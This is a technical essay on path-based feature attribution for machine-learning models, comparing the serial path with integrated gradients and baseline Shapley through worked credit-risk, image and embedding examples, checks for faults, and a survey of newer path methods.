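Seven more people raise the prediction from 1 to 6, but under integrated gradients the attribution to people falls from 1 to 0, because the number of tandems limits the prediction at every point on the new straight line. The serial path avoids this fall, but its explanation of the second outing is also one-sided. It attributes nothing to the tandems, because there are enough of them at every point until the prediction stops rising. Demand monotonicity doesn't rule out such a division of the total, because it only constrains how an attribution responds to a change in its own feature.

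Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which a variant of the Shapley method that averages over the training data lacks this property. For the model 100·x + y and a small data set, raising y from 0 to 1 changes y's attribution from positive to negative. They warn that a reader could wrongly conclude that the model is not monotone.

They also use the property to distinguish the two established methods. Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only such method is integrated gradients. They derive both results by rewriting each attribution problem as two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that an earlier paper criticised this step because predictions differ too much from costs, and they give a new proof for integrated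 gradients. The serial path appears in neither result because it is not scale invariant.

### When the requirement is worth having

Lenders often build monotone models, so that one more missed payment never lowers the predicted risk of default. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen 2023; not the Chen who ran the laboratory experiments) examines whether explanations of such models are also monotone. The question matters legally in the United States, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has confirmed that companies must explain credit denials in detail even when they use machine learning.

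Chen recommends baseline Shapley where demand monotonicity is needed. Integrated gradients satisfies a weaker requirement. If the model's output increases with a feature, and that feature's value is above the baseline, its attribution is never negative. Every path on which no feature reverses direction satisfies this requirement, including the serial path.

Chen also argues that demand monotonicity may sometimes be unnecessary. In Chen's example, the predicted risk is F = min(0.2·x1 + 0.1·x2, 0.3), where x1 counts payments more than two months overdue and x2 counts payments one to two months overdue. With one of each, linearity gives attributions of 0.2 and 0.1. With two of each, the risk is still 0.3, and Chen suggests attributing 0.15 to each kind, because the less serious payments could also reach the cap on their own if there were enough of them. The more overdue payments would then get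 a lower attribution with two of each kind than with one of each.

The example doesn't by itself show that the proposed attributions violate demand monotonicity, because it raises both counts and demand monotonicity compares inputs that differ in only one feature. When both counts are two, the serial path, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley all give attributions of 0.2 and 0.1.

Chen also suggests using the applicant's earlier record as the baseline. If the only change since then is more missed payments, any path method attributes the whole increase in risk to them. This explains to a borrower why a score has changed, but it doesn't help compare two applicants with no shared history.

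Integrated gradients always satisfies another of Chen's requirements, but baseline Shapley and the serial path can violate it. In the same model, a long-overdue payment always adds at least as much risk as a shorter one, so its attribution per payment should be at least as high. With four long-overdue payments and one shorter one, the serial path raises both counts together, and the risk reaches its cap when each count is 1. The serial path therefore attributes 0.2 to the long-overdue payments and 0.1 to the shorter one, or 0.05 and 0.1 per payment. Integrated gradients gives about 0.067 and 0.033 per payment.

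*Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing* (2024) applies demand monotonicity only in some situations, such as the effect of interest rates on a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity. Any rise in the rate lowers the bond's price, whatever the size of that payment.

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies the idea to language models that read financial text, where a more positive word should get a higher attribution. It uses baseline Shapley to explain why a model called FinBERT scores a sentence about strong earnings at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.04 for a neutral baseline sentence. The word "strong" gets 0.95 of the difference. The paper rejects integrated gradients for this task because the method needs derivatives, which words don't have. Turning the words into lists of numbers would supply derivatives, but might not preserve the order from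 weaker to stronger words. The same objection applies to the serial path.

The guarantee also covers only one feature at a time. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) sets a stricter requirement for features that belong together, such as several measures of overdue debt: raising one of them should not lower the group's total attribution. Suppose F = min(x1 + x2, 2)·x3, where features 1 and 2 form a group and all baselines are zero. At (0, 2, 2), the serial attributions are 0, 2 and 2. Raising x1 to 2 leaves the output at 4, but the attributions become 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Feature 1's attribution rises, consistent with the guarantee, but the group's total falls from 2 to 1. The total also falls from 2 to 1 with integrated gradients and from 2 to 1.33 with baseline Shapley.

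## Checking a serial explanation for faults

A serial explanation can pass the completeness check and still mislead. Six further checks catch the likely faults. The first ones need only a few extra model runs, and the last concerns whether the model's output along the path is meaningful.

### Feature scale

The serial path depends on the units of each feature, so the analyst should compute the explanation on raw features and again on standardized ones, which are measured in standard deviations. If the two explanations rank the features differently, the ranking depends on the units.

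Suppose an applicant has been in the same job 10 years longer than the baseline applicant and earns $20,000 more. The model's score rises by the product of the two differences, with income in thousands of dollars, which is 10 × 20 = 200. The standard deviations are 12 years for time in the job and $40,000 for income.

| Units | Years in job | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, income in dollars | 0.05 | 199.95 |
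| Serial, income in thousands of dollars | 50 | 150 |
| Serial, standardized | 140 | 60 |
| Integrated gradients, any of these | 100 | 100 |

Standardizing changes which feature comes first. It also makes the explanation depend on the sample used to compute the standard deviations. If the standard deviation of income is $60,000 in a new sample, the serial attributions become 160 and 40, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

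Many programs standardize the features before passing them to the model, and code that computes gradients usually starts from the standardized values. The path then uses standardized units, whether or not the analyst chose them.

With many features, a rank correlation is a convenient way to compare two runs. It equals 1 when both runs put the features in the same order. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses it to test whether the order is stable when the path comes from independently trained generative models.

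Disagreement between two methods is weaker evidence of a fault than disagreement between two runs of one method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Krishna and others, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Two runs of one method on the same prediction should agree much more closely.

The remedy is to fix the conversion rates before looking at any explanation, store them with the model and report them with the results. If nobody can defend a set of rates and the ranking depends on them, the serial path is unsuitable. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions when a feature's unit changes. Baseline Shapley does too, and its attributions also stay the same under non-linear changes, such as replacing income by its logarithm.

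### Features that get no credit

The next check is for features that matter to the prediction but get almost no credit. An example is F = x1·g(x2), where g is a steep gate that is 0 when x2 is below 2 and 1 when it is above. F could be a sales bonus for staff with more than two years of service. With a zero baseline and an input of (1, 3), F rises from 0 to 1.

On the serial path, both features rise to 1 together. The gate stays closed as they rise, so changes in x1 have no effect on F. Then x1 stops, and the gate opens while x2 rises alone, so x2 gets credit for the whole change in F.

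On the straight line, the gate opens two thirds of the way along, at (2/3, 2). F jumps by 2/3 there, and x2 gets that amount. The gate stays open over the last third of the line, so x1 gets the remaining 1/3. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2, because it averages over the two orders and whichever feature comes second gets everything.

| Path | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 |
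| Baseline Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Serial, run backwards from the input | 1 | 0 |

Under the serial path, a feature gets no credit after it stops changing, so x1 gets nothing for an interaction that begins later, regardless of how important x1 is. If the gate opened at 0.5 instead of 2, x1 would get 0.5 under the serial path and 5/6 under integrated gradients.

The sign of this fault is a tiny attribution for a feature whose removal has a large effect. An analyst can find such features by resetting each one to its baseline, leaving the others at their input values, and recording how much the prediction changes. Here, resetting x1 lowers F from 1 to 0. This takes one model run per feature, and when there are many features, the analyst can reset them in groups.

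The last row of the table shows a second test, in which the features start together at their input values, move back at equal speed and stop at their baselines. The attributions are the changes along this route with the signs reversed. Here x1 falls from 1 to 0 while the gate is open, so it gets the whole change. A large gap between the forward and backward results means that the order in which features stop determines the attributions.

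The backward path is useful for this comparison but is a poor replacement for the serial path because it lacks demand monotonicity. For F = min(x1, 1)·g(x2), raising x1 from 1 to 2 while x2 stays at 3 lowers x1's backward attribution from 1 to 0.

If a feature fails these tests, the analyst can report the effect of removing it next to its attribution, or switch to integrated gradients. Changing the units until x1 gets some credit doesn't fix the problem, because the analyst is then choosing the scale to get that result.

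### Ties between features

For F = max(x1, x2), the serial path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) follows the line x1 = x2 until both features reach 1. The gradient of F does not exist on that line, but a program still returns a number, which depends on how the software treats ties.

| Treatment of a tie | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole slope goes to x1 | 1 | 2 |
| The whole slope goes to x2 | 0 | 3 |
| Each gets half | 0.5 | 2.5 |

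All three rows add up to 3, so completeness cannot detect the problem. (Software that gave each feature the full slope would produce 1 and 3, which fails the check.)

The answer can even depend on how someone wrote the model. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that max(x1, x2) equals ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. It also equals ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1. If the software takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, x1 gets 0 under the first form and 1 under the second. The serial path then violates implementation invariance in practice, although it satisfies it in theory.

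Integrated gradients meets this tie only when the two displacements are equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the input (1, 1) as an example where the attribution does not exist. At (1, 3), x2 is larger than x1 all along the straight line, so it receives the full attribution of 3.

Ties are likely in image models. Many of them apply the same small filter at every position and then keep only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, a step called max-pooling. Under a low brightness ceiling, much of the image is a uniform grey, so the filter gives the same output at neighbouring positions and they tie for the maximum. The tie rule then determines which pixels get the credit. It doesn't change the total credit for a grey area, except near the area's edges, so attributions for regions are more reliable than attributions for single pixels.

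You can test for ties by shifting one baseline value slightly and running the path again. With a baseline of (0.001, 0), x1 gets 0.999 and x2 gets 2. With (0, 0.001), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 2.999, so a change of a thousandth in the baseline moves about a third of the credit.

One remedy is to average over many small random shifts, which gives about 0.5 and 2.5. Another is to replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while computing the explanation. Softplus has a slope of 1/2 at zero, so both ways of writing the maximum give the even split. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients attributions for networks with ReLU and max functions agree with those for their softplus approximations. On the serial path, softplus also determines how ties are split.

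For this maximum, integrated gradients is fragile when the input changes, whereas the serial path is fragile when the baseline changes. Integrated gradients gives x2 all the credit at (1, 1.001) and x1 all of it at (1.001, 1), while the serial path with an even split gives both features about 0.5 at either input. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which integrated gradients can be hypersensitive to the input in this way.

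### Rotated embeddings

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds long. Readers want one attribution per token, so analysts add up the attributions of the embedding's coordinates. Individual coordinates often have no meaning, and a different set of axes would describe the same embedding equally well.

For integrated gradients, the token's total does not depend on the axes. Let d_k be the displacement of token k's embedding and ∇_k F the gradient with respect to that embedding. The total is

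$$\int_0^1 \nabla_k F\cdot d_k\,d\alpha .$$

A rotation turns both vectors by the same angle, so their dot product stays the same. The straight line also passes through the same points whichever axes are used.

The serial path can change when an embedding's axes are rotated. Suppose token A's embedding moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4), and token B has one coordinate, which moves from 0 to 5. The model is F = (0.6·a1 + 0.8·a2)·b, which rises from 0 to 25. If token A's first axis pointed along its displacement, the embedding would move from (0, 0) to (5, 0), and the same model would be F = r1·b, where r1 is the new first coordinate.

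| Path | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, original axes | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| Serial, rotated axes | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Integrated gradients, either axes | 12.5 | 12.5 |

With the original axes, token A's two coordinates rise together and finish at levels 3 and 4, before token B finishes. A token whose displacement is spread over many coordinates finishes sooner than one with an equally large displacement along a single axis.

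One can check whether the token totals depend on an arbitrary choice of axes by computing the capped path in a few randomly rotated coordinate systems and rotating each point back before running the model. If the totals change noticeably between rotations, they depend on the axes.

The remedy is to let whole tokens move at equal speed. Let |d_k| be the length of d_k, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and let e′_k be token k's baseline embedding. Each token follows a straight line of its own and stops when it has covered its full length:

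$$\gamma_k(t)=e'_k+\frac{\min(t,|d_k|)}{|d_k|}\,d_k,\qquad A_k=\int_0^{|d_k|}\nabla_kF(\gamma(t))\cdot\frac{d_k}{|d_k|}\,dt .$$

Tokens that do not move get zero. Rotating the embedding changes neither lengths nor dot products, so the attributions stay the same. In the example, both tokens' displacements have length 5, and each token gets 12.5. Changes in longer displacements do not affect the attribution of a token with a shorter one, just as with single features on the ordinary serial path. The attributions still depend on using length to measure a token's change, so stretching one coordinate of the embedding would alter them. Integrated gradients gives the same token totals even after stretching.

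Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on explaining the inner layers of networks, makes a stronger argument for the straight line. It requires that when a layer's axes are chosen so that the whole activation lies along one of them, that coordinate gets all the credit and the others get none. It sketches a proof that only the straight line meets both this requirement and the usual axioms. The sketch relies on Friedman's theorem, which carries over to models only with an extra condition. One commenter was sceptical of integrated gradients in general and doubted that attributions need to add up to the total.

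The requirement makes sense for layers that have no natural axes, but less sense for age and income, since nobody needs an explanation in terms of a mixture of the two. The token variant meets the requirement for rotations within a single token, because each token moves in a straight line.

### Split and duplicated features

Splitting a feature changes serial attributions for the same reason that splitting a demand changes serial cost shares. Suppose a model's risk score is the square of total debt, and an applicant owes 3 on credit cards and 3 on a car loan. From a zero baseline, the cards and the loan each get 18. If the data instead list three cards with 1 on each, all four debts rise together to 1, and then the loan rises alone to 3. The cards now get 12 in total and the loan gets 24. Integrated gradients gives the cards and the loan 18 each in both cases.

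The effect reverses when the model levels off. If the score is total debt capped at 3, the cards and the loan get 1.5 each when the cards are treated as one feature. With three separate cards, the cards get 2.25 in total and the loan gets 0.75.

Exact copies are less of a problem. If a table contains the same column twice and the model uses the average of the two, both copies have the full displacement and rise together, so their combined attribution equals that of the single column. This also holds for integrated gradients, but it can fail for baseline Shapley. For F = x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, baseline Shapley attributes 1/2 to x1. If the model instead uses the average of two copies of x1, the copies together get 7/12.

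The analyst should look for columns that are pieces of a larger quantity, merge them and run the path again. If the totals change, the explanation depends on how the quantity was split into columns.

If the model requires the pieces as separate inputs, the analyst can move them as one block, which should travel a distance equal to the sum of their displacements. In the debt example, each card then rises at a third of the loan's speed, and the attributions return to 18 and 18. The length formula for tokens would not restore these attributions, because it gives three displacements of 1 a length of about 1.73 instead of 3.

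### Unfamiliar inputs along the path

A model's output is reliable only for inputs similar to its training data. The serial path can pass through inputs unlike any in that data, such as a nearly uniform grey image, where the model's gradients may be arbitrary.

One symptom of a faulty serial explanation is a prediction that swings up and down along the path while its net change is small. This can be measured by adding up the absolute values of all the contributions at every step and dividing by the absolute value of the net change in the prediction. The ratio is 1 if every contribution has the same sign. A ratio far above the straight line's suggests that the serial path passes through regions where the prediction varies less smoothly.

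It also helps to measure how far each intermediate input lies from its nearest real example. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which routes its path through the genotypes of real people, compares a subject's distance to the nearest observed neighbour with the distance to the baseline. If the neighbour is no closer than the baseline, there is little real data to route the path through.

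Routing the path through real examples keeps completeness, and each leg can still be serial. But a feature may rise on one leg and fall on another, so the method loses demand monotonicity. The simpler remedy is a baseline that resembles real data, such as a typical applicant instead of a row of zeros.

Ward and colleagues tested how much the path matters when some regions contain no data. They drew 600 points with two features from two overlapping clusters centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The clusters were stretched along the line x1 = x2, so the features rose and fell together. They trained a classifier made of randomized decision trees to tell two classes apart, then explained its scores for 20 points on that line. They compared baseline Shapley with the straight-line path, averaging each method's attributions over all 600 points as baselines.

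At first both methods gave the two features nearly equal credit. The researchers then retrained the classifier with extra points spread evenly over the area, so that its training data also covered the region away from the line.

| Extra training points | Baseline Shapley, feature 1 relative to feature 2 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 100 | more than 2 at most | little change |
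| 200 | up to 6 | relatively stable |

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the edge paths, which run through corners where the classifier has seen little data. They advise using the straight line when there is no more meaningful choice. But the classifier also learned something true from the extra points about those corners, where the classes are not symmetric. The straight-line explanation is stable partly because it is insensitive to what the classifier learned there.

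They describe and draw the serial path but do not test it. In their set-up it would probably stay close to the data too, because every point they explain has x1 = x2. While both features move in the same direction at equal speed, the gap between them stays constant, and when one stops, the other closes the gap. The path therefore never lies further from the centre line than its starting baseline. This depends on the units. If one feature were measured in units ten times smaller, the path would run close to an edge of the box.

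### Guided integrated gradients

Other bent paths have been tested more. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) proposed the best known one in *Guided Integrated Gradients* to remove the speckled noise that integrated gradients often produces on images. They trace part of the noise to large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight line.

Their path avoids these gradients by choosing which pixels to move at each step. It computes new gradients, then moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients among those that have not reached their final brightness. Like the serial path, it stops each feature when it reaches its final value, but the order depends on the model's gradients instead of the displacements. It uses roughly as many gradient evaluations as the straight line, but the steps for one image cannot run in parallel.

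The path can stray far from the straight line. One way to limit this is to cut the line into segments and run the method on each one, so that the path has to return to the line at the joins, called anchors.

Anchors can also be used on the serial path. For F = x1·x2 at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, one anchor at the midpoint changes the serial attributions from 0.5 and 2.5 to 1 and 2. Nine evenly spaced anchors change them to 1.4 and 1.6, close to the 1.5 that integrated gradients gives each feature. But each anchor depends on all the displacements, so a small feature is again not protected from larger ones.

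To score the methods, people marked the relevant parts of each image. A score of 1 means every marked pixel ranks above every unmarked one, and a random ranking would score 0.5. The table gives results for two sets of ordinary photographs and for 165 retinal scans, in which the model looks for diabetic eye disease.

| Method | ImageNet photographs, Inception model | Open Images photographs | Retina scans |
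|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the model | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Departing from the straight-line path improves the score on the photographs, but without anchors it sharply lowers the score on the retina scans, to below that of the edge detector. An edge detector also beats integrated gradients on Open Images even though it does not use the model, so agreement with human markings is weak evidence about what the model used.

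A second measure, which doesn't use human markings, reveals only the regions that a method ranks highly and records how confident the model becomes. On Open Images, the guided path without anchors scores 0.634 on this measure, below integrated gradients at 0.694, while 40 anchors raise it to 0.734. The unanchored path therefore improves on the straight line by one measure but not the other.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also test methods on closed loops, which start and end at the same image. They argue that every feature's total over the loop should be zero, and their method comes closer to this than integrated gradients. But integrated gradients need not give zero even with exact arithmetic, so the test measures more than noise. For F = x1·x2 and the loop from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) and back, x1 gets −0.5 and x2 gets 0.5.

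### Newer paths and the missing benchmark

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) reverses the guided method by following the directions in which the model's output changes most, to concentrate the credit on a few pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares both methods with its own path, which adds an image's largest structures first and its fine detail last. The score is the model's confidence when highly ranked pixels are added first, minus its confidence when they are removed first, so higher is better.

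| Path | ImageNet, ResNet18 model | Flower photographs, VGG16 model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.318 |
| Smallest gradients first | 0.251 | 0.259 |
| Largest changes first | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Largest structures first | 0.342 | 0.322 |

Two paths with opposite orders both beat the straight line on ImageNet and lose to it on the flowers, so it is hard to draw a general lesson about which features should move first. The spectral path wins in both columns, but by very little on the flowers. In a pilot study on text, it approached the straight line's results only when its settings made it nearly straight. The paper also says that its argument for how to build the path does not prove that the attributions are faithful to the model.

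Work on path methods has continued, but in other directions:

- *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with curves that are shortest under a measure of distance taken from the model.
- Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the path by the model's predictions, which move from the original answer towards equal probabilities for all classes. On six image models, one measure improved clearly, and the results on others were competitive.
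- *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) follows the model's average response to a changing distribution of inputs, instead of its response to one input at a time.
- *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines on the straight line, which amounts to giving different weights to different parts of the same line.
- *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) changes how the features divide each step's change in output, whatever the path.

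There appears to be no published benchmark of the serial path on a real model. The spectral paper leaves this path out of its comparison, Martino and Tschiatschek do not compare their method with it, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* omits it from a table of seven path-based methods. Part of the reason may be the 2017 claim, repeated in the guided paper and the 2025 paper, that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every model.

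A first benchmark would take little extra work, because anyone repeating the spectral comparison could add the serial path with the same black baseline and 200 steps. Greyscale images would be easiest to start with, because all their pixels share a unit and a baseline. The benchmark should also score an edge detector, and a second run with softplus in place of ReLU would show how much of the result comes from ties.
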